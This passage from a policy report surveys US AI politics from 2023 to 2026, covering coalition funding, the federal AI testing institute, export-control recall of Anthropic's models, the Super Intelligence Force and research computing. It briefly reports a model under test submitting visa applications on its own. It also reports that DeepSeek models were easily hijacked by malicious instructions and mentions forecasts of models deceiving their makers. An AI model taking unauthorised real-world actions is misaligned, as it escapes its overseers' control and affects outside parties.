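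By September 2026, Trump's officials were using "effective altruism" as a term of abuse. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes a post from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) that contrasted it with "Americanism". The attacks have not calmed the public, and 63% of Americans in a Politico poll she cites saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The attacks have not kept fellows out of government either, since Rutgers University lists the Department of War and the White House among the places where Horizon has put them.

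### Who pays for each coalition

Longtermist money is the easiest to follow because so much of it comes from one couple. By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, and the total is certainly higher now. The foundation, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has kept up its old relationships. In May 2025 it gave RAND another $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). Moskovitz also moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit personally, but a charity that funds AI policy now holds shares in an AI company.

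Much of Horizon's funding is hard to trace to its original donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave $11.8 million. Nearly $17.7 million, or 59%, came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at large charities that let donors recommend grants without appearing in the recipient's records. Some of this money may also be the couple's, because Open Philanthropy has made grants through such an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave Horizon $6.5 million. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, which also place experts in government.

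Progressives have no single patron of that size, but their foundations have begun to pool money. In October 2025 ten of them, including MacArthur, Ford, Omidyar and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, a pledge of $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, which is nominally comparable to the longtermists' funding. But the pledge covers education, culture and the economy as well as democracy and security, and much of the money will go to work that never reaches legislators. Unions and consumer groups also lobby on AI out of their general budgets, and they rarely disclose how much they spend on it.

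The hawks' funding is the hardest to add up. Schmidt set up and funds, through his philanthropy, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which began in 2021 to continue the work of a government commission on AI that he had chaired. No reliable total exists for his spending on AI policy. Think tanks that favour a hard line on China also take money from companies, governments and conservative donors for work on many subjects, and a grant's "national security" label may not show whether it pays for a paper on chips. Some hawks also work on longtermist money. Open Philanthropy has funded CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, all of which have supplied arguments or people for the limits on chip sales.

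Other donors overlap too. Horizon's supporters include the family fund of Joe Lonsdale, a founder of the military software company Palantir, and the Packard Foundation, which gave Horizon $75,000 in 2024 and then joined Humanity AI. Adding up each coalition's money would therefore count some dollars twice and miss others. None of these sums includes election spending, which the donors make through different organisations.

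## The federal AI testing institute

Two days after Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. She placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Longtermists were its strongest supporters. The Trump administration later kept the institute, renamed it and focused it on national security and Chinese models. In 2026 the government gained far more say over new models than the institute had ever had, but gave most of it to other agencies.

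### What the institute was for

NIST writes standards but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. Raimondo wanted the institute to help write standards for testing AI models, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers a place to study both new dangers and harms that AI was already causing. These goals included concerns of both longtermists and progressives.

No law required companies to give the institute access to their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, mainly to see how much the models could help with biology, hacking and software engineering. Both companies could still release a model whatever the testers found.

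The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised the White House on economic policy. Raimondo also recruited more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups into a consortium to work with the institute. The consortium was a cheap source of expertise for an institute that began with hardly any staff.

### The House letter and the Christiano appointment

The first serious complaint came from both parties in Congress. In December 2023 Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, and other committee leaders wrote to NIST's director. They had learned that the institute planned to pay outside organisations for research, and they could find no public call for proposals. They also criticised the field of AI safety, writing that its researchers tended to cite one another, seldom revised their work in response to outside experts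 and disagreed about basic definitions. Press reports named RAND, which Open Philanthropy funded, as an expected partner. NIST answered that it was looking at ways to run a competition for the funding.

The complaint about procurement was sound, since a standards agency should not choose its research partners in private. The complaint about quality was also fair, since much of the field published on blogs and skipped peer review. But NIST had few other experts to turn to, because few people had tested whether a chatbot could help somebody make a pathogen, and most of them belonged to the community that the committee distrusted.

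NIST faced the same problem in hiring. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Critics inside the agency reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would damage its reputation for objectivity. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on aligning language models with human wishes, and had helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose staff tested GPT-4 before its release. He had also said publicly that there might be an even chance of "doom" soon after AI reached human level.

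Raimondo appointed him head of AI safety in April anyway. Hardly anyone was better qualified to run the tests, and no public wave of resignations followed. But the staff reasonably worried about trust, because rival companies accept NIST's measurements only as long as they think the agency has no agenda of its own.

The Commerce Department described Christiano's job as testing frontier models for capabilities that mattered to national security. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute AI companies' main government contact for voluntary testing. The institute therefore had a security mission before Trump returned to office, and a Republican who did not worry about machines escaping human control could still defend it.

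### How the institute survived

By then the institute also had support from business. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and nonprofits, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, sent Congress a letter asking it to establish the institute in law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the longtermist lobbying group, helped to organise the letter. Congress did not act, so the new administration could have closed the institute without its approval.

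Kelly left within weeks of Trump's return to office. No one from the institute went with Vice President JD Vance to the AI summit in Paris that February, where he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires, including much of the institute's staff, though the agency eventually dismissed far fewer. Wired reported that in March NIST sent consortium members new terms that left out AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added the reduction of "ideological bias".

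In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He gave the center a mandate consisting mostly of national security work. The table compares that mandate with the institute's earlier one.

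| | What changed | Whom it served |
|---|---|---|
| **Dropped** | "Safety" in the name | Accelerationists |
| **Dropped** | Fairness and responsible AI as aims for outside partners | Accelerationists and opponents of "woke AI", at the progressives' expense |
| **Kept** | Voluntary agreements to test companies' models | Longtermists, and companies that wanted one contact in government |
| **Kept** | Tests for help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Longtermists and hawks |
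| **Kept** | Voluntary guidelines and standards | Companies, and longtermists who hoped to build on them |
| **Added** | Assessments of foreign models, including hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence | Hawks |
| **Added** | Tracking how far other countries have come in AI | Hawks |
| **Added** | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American products | Accelerationists |

Longtermists lost the institute's old name but kept most of the testing they cared about, while progressives lost nearly everything the institute had offered them. Longtermists did suffer a partial setback, because Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, a word that fits a model's skill at hacking better than a forecast that some later model will deceive its makers.

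CAISI's new work gave hawks useful evidence in September 2025, when its staff reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than American ones and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. Trump's AI Action Plan had given CAISI a long list of further tasks that July. Just Security found that even some safety advocates gave qualified support to many of the plan's recommendations.

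No insider has explained publicly why Lutnick kept the institute. He most likely did so because by 2025 its tests were useful to hawks and to the companies, and it cost very little. Longtermist support alone would probably not have saved it, since the administration was removing longtermist vocabulary from the consortium's terms three months before it renamed the institute.

### Money and staff

Congress did not provide new money for the new mandate. In July 2023, before the institute existed, a House subcommittee proposed $15 million for NIST's work on AI standards and risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For fiscal 2024, Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million. Biden then requested nearly $50 million for the institute and related AI work in 2025, but Congress passed a stopgap law that largely kept spending at the old levels.

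| Fiscal year | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Congress |
| 2025 | Roughly the 2024 level, plus part of a $10 million loan | Stopgap law; Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology |
| 2026 | About $15 million | Up to $10 million from Congress, plus the rest of the loan |
| 2027, requested | $27 million | Trump's budget: an $11 million base and $16 million for expansion |
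| 2027, proposed | $100 million a year until 2029 | Draft House bill |

The figures for 2026 and the 2027 request come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy has helped fund. Even $15 million is less than 1% of what Congress gave NIST for 2026. The extra $16 million in the request would pay for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress at home and abroad. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that Trump requested this increase while proposing cuts to NIST overall.

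Staff numbers are much harder to document than funding. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for roughly 43 people with nothing left for computing or contractors, so CAISI can probably afford fewer.

The think tank also estimated what CAISI would need to do all its work under the Action Plan. It calculated the staff required for each task, added contractors, computing and support staff, and arrived at $84 million a year. A minimal version, with basic tests and little contact with industry or foreign governments, would cost $26 million, almost exactly what Trump requested. Supporters of a larger CAISI have an interest in a high estimate, but the comparison with Britain also supports a larger budget. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget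 on testing AI as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million.

Some Republicans agree that CAISI needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Representative Jay Obernolte at a House hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. Obernolte sits on the committee whose leaders had written the sceptical letter of 2023. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft bill that proposes $100 million a year and would also establish CAISI in law, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Kratsios's support and Obernolte's draft show how respectable testing models had become, although a draft bill does not itself fund CAISI.

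### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model far better than its predecessors at breaking into computer systems. Officials had expected such a model for over a year but had no plan. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and hospitals from hackers, still could not use the model.

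Trump responded by signing an order on 2 June, after backing away from an earlier draft in May. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials write a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's codebreaking and electronic spying agency, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer helps officials choose.

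Each step is voluntary for the developer. Trump's lawyers added a clause saying that the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. They also left CAISI out of the text. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA run the process, and NIST's director is one of several officials they must consult.

Observers disagreed at once about who had won. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on LessWrong, called the order a fairly major victory for the administration's safety contingent and a significant loss for David Sacks and the accelerationists. Its author had expected much larger concessions after Trump rejected the May draft. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found only two notable differences between the draft and the final order. The draft had allowed up to 90 days of early access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, and it had left the commerce secretary out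 of the consultations. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, argued instead that accelerationists were still in control, because the administration had considered licensing and then dropped it.

CSIS was right that the text did not require companies to do anything. But a licensing office would need a classified test and a list of covered models to start work, and accelerationists had spent three years trying to prevent such an office. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat praised the structure and regretted only that Trump had not made it compulsory. Staff at IAPS, an AI policy institute, welcomed the benchmarks as the foundation for a more systematic approach.

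### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. On 12 June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable, barring foreigners from using them. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, probably because export rules can cover foreigners inside the United States as well as customers abroad, and an online service cannot easily check its users' citizenship. The models became available again on 1 July.

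Hawks had promoted export controls to keep chips from China. Here the department used them on finished software from an American company, which in effect recalled it at home. The Brennan Center (2026), a civil liberties and law institute, called the ban chaotic and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026), Justin Hendrix treated the episode as further evidence that companies and the public needed more stable rules.

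Next, on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said officials had asked for it instead of the open launch the company had planned. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the government is in effect licensing AI models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together the steps do, because officials set a standard in secret, decide who gets a model early, and have shown that they can take a model off the market. After 12 June every developer knew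 what might follow a refusal, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary only in name.

The weak point in this argument is that it rests on only two cases. Within a month, the government forced one company to withdraw its models and asked another to delay, both in response to a sudden jump in hacking ability. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to be careful with a powerful model, and Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But when the press can report that a company has received permission to launch, the government is doing the main job of a licensing office, whatever Trump's order calls the arrangement.

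Federal testing lacks most of the protections that an ordinary licence applicant has: published criteria, a decision by some date and the right to challenge a refusal in court. The administration finished its framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether developers could share models with other governments. J. Benton Heath, in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), objects that such broad discretion lets the president bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

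Conner worries that secret rules would allow favouritism. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. He has no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over the company's military work, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether it made a decision for security reasons or out of a grudge.

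He wants Congress to keep the power but have presidents use it to restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether they were under review. That seems a modest request, since knowing the threshold would not show a company how to cheat on the tests.

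The objection that licensing helps China also returned. The intelligence firm Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases would slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Accelerationists had used that argument against safety advocates in 2023, but by June 2026 it applied equally well to the NSA and the Commerce Department.

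### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the Trump White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the accord raised questions about enforcement.

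On 4 October Trump announced a task force to oversee federal work on AI, which he called the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the named members comes from NIST. They include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Carter (2026) reported that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

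*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an accident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". In mid-October it adopted a charter and began work with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

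On 3 December the White House published dates for the promises in the accord. By 31 December 2026 each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

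Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the methods resemble the rules on public companies' accounts. Those rules work because the law sets accounting standards, a public board inspects the auditors, and executives who sign false accounts can go to prison. So far, an AI company can choose its own auditor and write the standards it is audited against. Longtermists have asked for outside audits since 2023, so even a weak version counts as progress for them. Whether the audits become stronger depends on what the companies let the auditors see and publish.

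### Security arguments and safety arguments

The institute's history allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of argument, because its staff did similar tests under both. Congress provided similar funding under each: up to $10 million for 2024, when the institute had "safety" in its name, and up to the same amount for 2026, when it did not. The administration has requested $27 million, less than Biden had asked for. The Institute for Progress notes that officials prepared the $27 million request before the release of Mythos.

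Security was a more effective argument than safety for keeping the institute open. In early 2025, few people in the administration would defend an office whose main purpose was AI safety, but several defended one that could report on DeepSeek. Treating AI as a security issue also gave officials powers that safety advocates had sought without success since 2023. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export rules that Congress had written for other purposes to remove two models from the market.

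The argument deserves only part of the credit, because the danger itself had also changed. By April 2026 officials could watch a model break into computers instead of relying on forecasts. A Democratic administration might well have acted on the same evidence, and safety groups would have said that Mythos was the kind of case they had warned about. Their earlier work also helped, since years of voluntary testing had made it normal for companies to show the government a model before release.

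The security agencies also chose a narrower problem than longtermists had in mind. The NSA's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, so its developer could release it under the June order without first offering the government access.

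## Federal research money, public computing and the AI Action Plan

CAISI's $15 million for 2026 is tiny compared with what four senators proposed to spend on AI research two years earlier. The coalitions are less divided over public money than over testing, because nearly everyone wants some of the money. They disagree about what it should pay for and whether most of it would go to companies that already dominate AI.

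### The $32 billion roadmap

On 15 May 2024 Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young published the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a 31-page roadmap that came out of their closed Insight Forums. The senators urged Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, and to reach that level as soon as possible.

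The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They proposed doubling non-defence research spending on AI every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The target was therefore hawkish from the start. Senior executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which all sell cloud computing, also sat on the commission.

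The four senators offered something to each coalition. For hawks, they wanted new computer systems and more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. For longtermists, they wanted money for the AI Safety Institute and for work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats that AI might worsen. For progressives, they wanted research on transparency and privacy, and computing for universities in all 50 states. The senators were much vaguer about regulation, mostly encouraging committees to look for gaps in existing law or to "consider" legislation.

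Five days later, Accountable Tech, AI Now and other progressive groups responded with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). It argued for binding law on eleven subjects, from racial justice to climate change, and listed 206 sources that senators could have used. The report noted that 41% of the forums' participants had ties to the technology industry. It also quoted the law professor Spencer Overton, who had counted 28 uses of "innovation" in the roadmap and three of "bias", two of them in the appendix.

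They complained that the senators had no plan for making innovation serve the public. They wanted funding for tools that check companies' claims about AI and for research on AI other than large generative models, and they wanted officials to judge research proposals by their social and climate effects. AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, separately warned that the $32 billion could strengthen the companies that own AI's infrastructure, and asked for assurances that it would not.

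The shadow report was wrong to say that Schumer had pledged $32 billion, since he and the three other senators could only encourage their colleagues to appropriate the money. It also called it "futile" to analyse the roadmap in depth, and it said a great deal about what to regulate but named no sum of its own for spending. But it was right that the senators had proposed a specific figure for spending and nothing nearly as definite for rules. Some allies were milder. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported many of the shadow report's goals but called the roadmap an important step towards bipartisan agreement.

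### What Congress appropriated

Congress fell far short of the target. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, received $9.06 billion in fiscal 2024. According to AERA's *FY 2026 Appropriations Packages Advanced for Federal Education Research Agencies*, Congress kept funding at that level in 2025, then cut it to $8.75 billion for 2026. The 2026 budget covers every science the agency supports, but it is little more than a quarter of what the senators wanted for AI alone.

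Individual AI programmes are far smaller. The largest AI research items that the Federation of American Scientists found in the fiscal 2024 spending bills, which came before the roadmap, were two Senate proposals of $135 million each, one for the Energy Department's science office and one for the National Institutes of Health. Most others were for $20 million or less.

Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's 2026 budget by 57%. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calculated that his request would have taken $4.2 billion from the main research account and three quarters of the money for science education. Congress instead kept the research account flat and, according to the University of Colorado, barred NSF from cutting any research directorate by more than 5%.

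Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, presented the bill partly as a way to counter China's growing investment in basic research, Federal Budget IQ reported. The Federation of American Scientists had noticed in 2023 that House members used hawkish language about China to justify more of their AI spending than senators did. This hawkish argument probably made it easier for Republicans to reject their own president's request, but universities in nearly every district gave them another reason to do so.

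Hawks also benefited more directly from the 2026 bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee lists at least $10 million more to enforce export licences for chips with Chinese users. In *House passes approps bill boosting funding for NIST, NAIRR, BIS*, MacKenzie writes that the longtermist group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed that money, along with increases for NIST and research computing.

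### How the National AI Research Resource works

That bill included $30 million for research computing, all of it for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Training or closely studying a large AI model can take thousands of chips, which few universities can afford. Researchers at the others must rent time from a cloud company, study smaller models or take a job in industry. NAIRR is meant to give them another way to get computing power.

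The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would have an office at NSF pool computing time, datasets, software and AI models from federal agencies, states, companies and charities. Researchers, teachers and students at American universities and nonprofits could apply for what their projects needed, as could government employees and small businesses that already had federal funding. Big technology companies could supply resources but would not normally qualify to use them. The office would have to offer some access free, and could charge certain users at cost. The bill excludes anyone working for the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

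Congress used the fiscal 2021 defence act to order a plan for NAIRR. The task force that wrote it reported in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computing, data and other resources. That averages about $430 million a year, so the $30 million for 2026 is about 7% of what the task force thought a full service needed each year.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required a pilot, which NSF began the following January with computing and software donated by companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. Axios (2024) reported that the pilot would last two years. It was still running in 2026, without a permanent legal basis.

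The CREATE AI Act would provide one. The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. Jay Obernolte and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill in March 2025. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, three of the roadmap's authors, introduced a Senate version with Cory Booker in April 2026. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill by 29 votes to 0. LegiScan's *US HB2385* showed no further action by early September.

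The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of support than it looks, because committee members did not have to agree on a sum. Neither the Senate bill nor the version before the House committee authorises a specific amount. At the same session, Obernolte withdrew an amendment to authorise $100 million for CAISI.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) also gives NSF discretion over whether to establish NAIRR. The agency's director must do so only after judging the pilot a success, and has no deadline for deciding. The 2025 version required the director to act within a year. Under another clause, an eligible institution "may not operate within a foreign country of concern". Read literally, that might exclude American universities with campuses in China, even though the bill is meant to widen access.

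### A public alternative or a subsidy?

Progressives have argued both for and against NAIRR, starting from the same fact. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) opens with a finding that access to the necessary computing and data is "often limited to very large technology companies". If only those companies can afford to study the most powerful models, the public must rely on them to report their models' faults. A university team with its own access to computing and data could check a company's claims about bias, or build a tool that no company would find profitable. The Economic Security Project, one of the groups behind the shadow report, therefore called for public investment in AI as well as regulation.

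The case against it depends on where the computing comes from. AI Now and the research institute Data & Society were already criticising the proposal in 2021, and the shadow report warned that licensing contracts could pass public money to companies that control AI's infrastructure. The 2025 House bill included public cloud providers among the sources of computing. An agency that rents machines from Amazon or Microsoft adds to their revenue, and it may also train students on their software. Donated computing brings the companies no rental revenue, but it may still train students on their software.

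The 2025 bill also allowed for computers kept on an institution's own premises, so NAIRR need not depend entirely on the cloud. Microsoft told the White House that it was investing over $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. By comparison, the programme's $30 million is too little to enrich a cloud company or to build a serious alternative to one. AI Now's warning would matter much more if funding from Congress approached $32 billion, because the government's choice between buying and renting machines would then affect the whole market.

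Hawks support NAIRR because giving more researchers good equipment should lead to more American discoveries and more people able to work in the field. Young, introducing the Senate bill, said that the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China", according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. In the bill, Young and his co-sponsors also encourage researchers to release the software they develop with NAIRR as open source, which is in some tension with that aim because anyone in China could then download it. A hawk can reply that trained people stay in America even if their code spreads abroad, and that openness helps American tools become the ones everybody uses.

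Longtermists care mainly about what share of the computing would go to safety research. General support for AI research could speed up development of the capabilities they fear, although $30 million buys far too little computing to train a frontier model. Academics could more realistically use NAIRR to test existing models, look for deceptive behaviour or study how models work internally. Companies may neglect such work if it delays a product or embarrasses them.

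The 2025 House bill addressed this concern. According to The Lobby News' *H.R. 2385*, it required the organisation running NAIRR to give a "significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects on privacy, ethics, safety, security and trustworthiness. The bill also made testing and evaluating AI systems one of NAIRR's purposes. The Senate bill and the text that Obernolte put before the House committee in June omit both provisions. Obernolte's text keeps a review of NAIRR's resources for safety, ethics and civil rights. The Senate bill requires no such review, though it has detailed rules on research security.

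Longtermists and progressives therefore both lost the same clause. Its broad list of subjects had let experts on discrimination and experts on loss of control over AI compete for the same reserved computing, and both must now compete with everyone else. The AI Policy Network, which lobbies on the risks of advanced AI, still supported the Senate bill. Its position makes sense because NSF could still favour safety projects when choosing among applicants, though a future director could just as easily ignore them.

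### What people asked for in the AI Action Plan

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covered research funding as part of a much wider programme. He had ordered the plan in his first week back in office. Officials invited public comments between 6 February and 15 March and received 10,068.

In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed these comments before the plan came out. They read 45 submissions closely and used Google's Gemini model to sort the full set by type of author and outlook. They discarded 485 comments as vague or off topic. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from what they called civil society.

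That last group included private individuals, universities and civil rights organisations, but also JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and the US Chamber of Commerce, so its average opinion means very little. The labels for people's outlooks are even less reliable, because the researchers told Gemini to class any comment about American leadership in international competition as hawkish. In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on about 85% of these labels. The comments are also not a representative sample of American opinion, since people who write to the White House about AI care unusually strongly about it. The close reading is more useful, because it shows what particular organisations wanted. The table compares some of their requests with the plan.

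| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms | No override, but agencies may consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds |
| Let developers release open models freely | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare | Federal encouragement for open models |
| More electricity for data centres | Amazon, Anthropic | Faster permits and work on the power grid |
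| Support NAIRR | Microsoft, US Chamber of Commerce | Continue the pilot and prepare a "lean" long-term operation |
| A centre for sharing information about AI security threats | True Ventures, an investment firm | A centre of this kind |
| Compulsory tests if models pose grave security risks | Anthropic | Security tests by CAISI in partnership with companies |
| Bias audits | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | None; NIST to remove diversity and misinformation from its risk guidelines |
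| Public comment before agencies buy AI | Electronic Frontier Foundation | Nothing |
| Stop companies training on creative work without permission | Hundreds of individuals | Nothing |

Companies did well, though they disagreed with one another. Meta opposed export controls on open models, for example, while Anthropic wanted limits on exporting some models. The AI Action Plan matched Meta's position on that point and Anthropic's on stricter enforcement of chip controls.

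Longtermists did better than one would expect for a group their size. Carvão and his colleagues found that almost no company except Anthropic stressed safety. Yet the plan includes government research on how to interpret and control AI models. It also includes screening of synthetic DNA orders, as Biden's executive order did. Civil rights groups got almost nothing. Both groups had asked for checks on AI systems, but longtermists could describe theirs as protection against foreign enemies and terrorists, and the administration was already hostile to talk of bias and equity.

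That the plan matches companies' requests does not prove that their comments influenced its contents. Trump's order had already called for removing barriers to AI, and David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who led the work, came from the technology industry. They would probably have written something similar even if nobody had commented.

University associations had asked for closer collaboration between academics and industry, and in the plan the administration promised support for basic AI research, scientific datasets and NAIRR. But the plan provided no money, and when the White House published it, Trump was still asking Congress to cut NSF by more than half. Congressional appropriators did more than the plan to help academics who needed federal grants.

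### Does security language protect the biggest companies?

Shortly before the plan appeared, the AI Now Institute argued that public support for AI tends to benefit large firms. It says companies have cited a race with China since the mid-2010s to resist regulation, including a federal privacy law and the antitrust bills of 2022. More recently, governments have used the same race to justify investment, subsidies and export controls. The institute argues that once officials treat a company's success as a matter of national security, they have reason to support it, to avoid regulating it and eventually to keep it from failing.

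AI Now traces this policy to Biden's advisers as well as Trump's. Biden attached some conditions to his support, and Trump removed them when he repealed the 2023 executive order. AI Now also points to OpenAI, which told the government that letting AI developers train on copyrighted work was a security imperative, a view on which publishers who object are an obstacle to beating China.

Hawks can answer that security policy often hurts the largest companies. AI Now concedes that limits on chip exports closed off a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. A year later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its best models. Big companies also don't receive all the money that the China argument helps to raise. Cole used that argument to support a bill that protected NSF's research grants, most of which go to universities. University laboratories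 might lose more than Microsoft if progressives persuaded Congress to drop the argument.

This is a good reply to the claim that security language always favours incumbents, but it is less effective against AI Now's complaint about conditions. In 2024 Kak and Myers West asked for assurances that public money would not concentrate power further, and neither the Action Plan nor the current CREATE AI bills include them. Congress could add them without giving up the China argument, for instance by requiring NSF to spend a fixed share of NAIRR's budget on publicly owned machines, or by restoring the computing reserved for safety and ethics.

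Appeals to security do not always succeed. OpenAI sought a copyright exemption on security grounds, but the AI Action Plan did not include one and left the question to the courts.

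## Limits on selling AI chips to China

Hawks and longtermists have worked together longer on export controls than on any other policy. Both groups have backed limits on selling advanced AI chips to China since the Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022. Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, has fought the limits with help from officials in Trump's White House, and in 2025 it won most of what it wanted. A year later, Congress was close to writing some of the limits into law.

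### How the controls work

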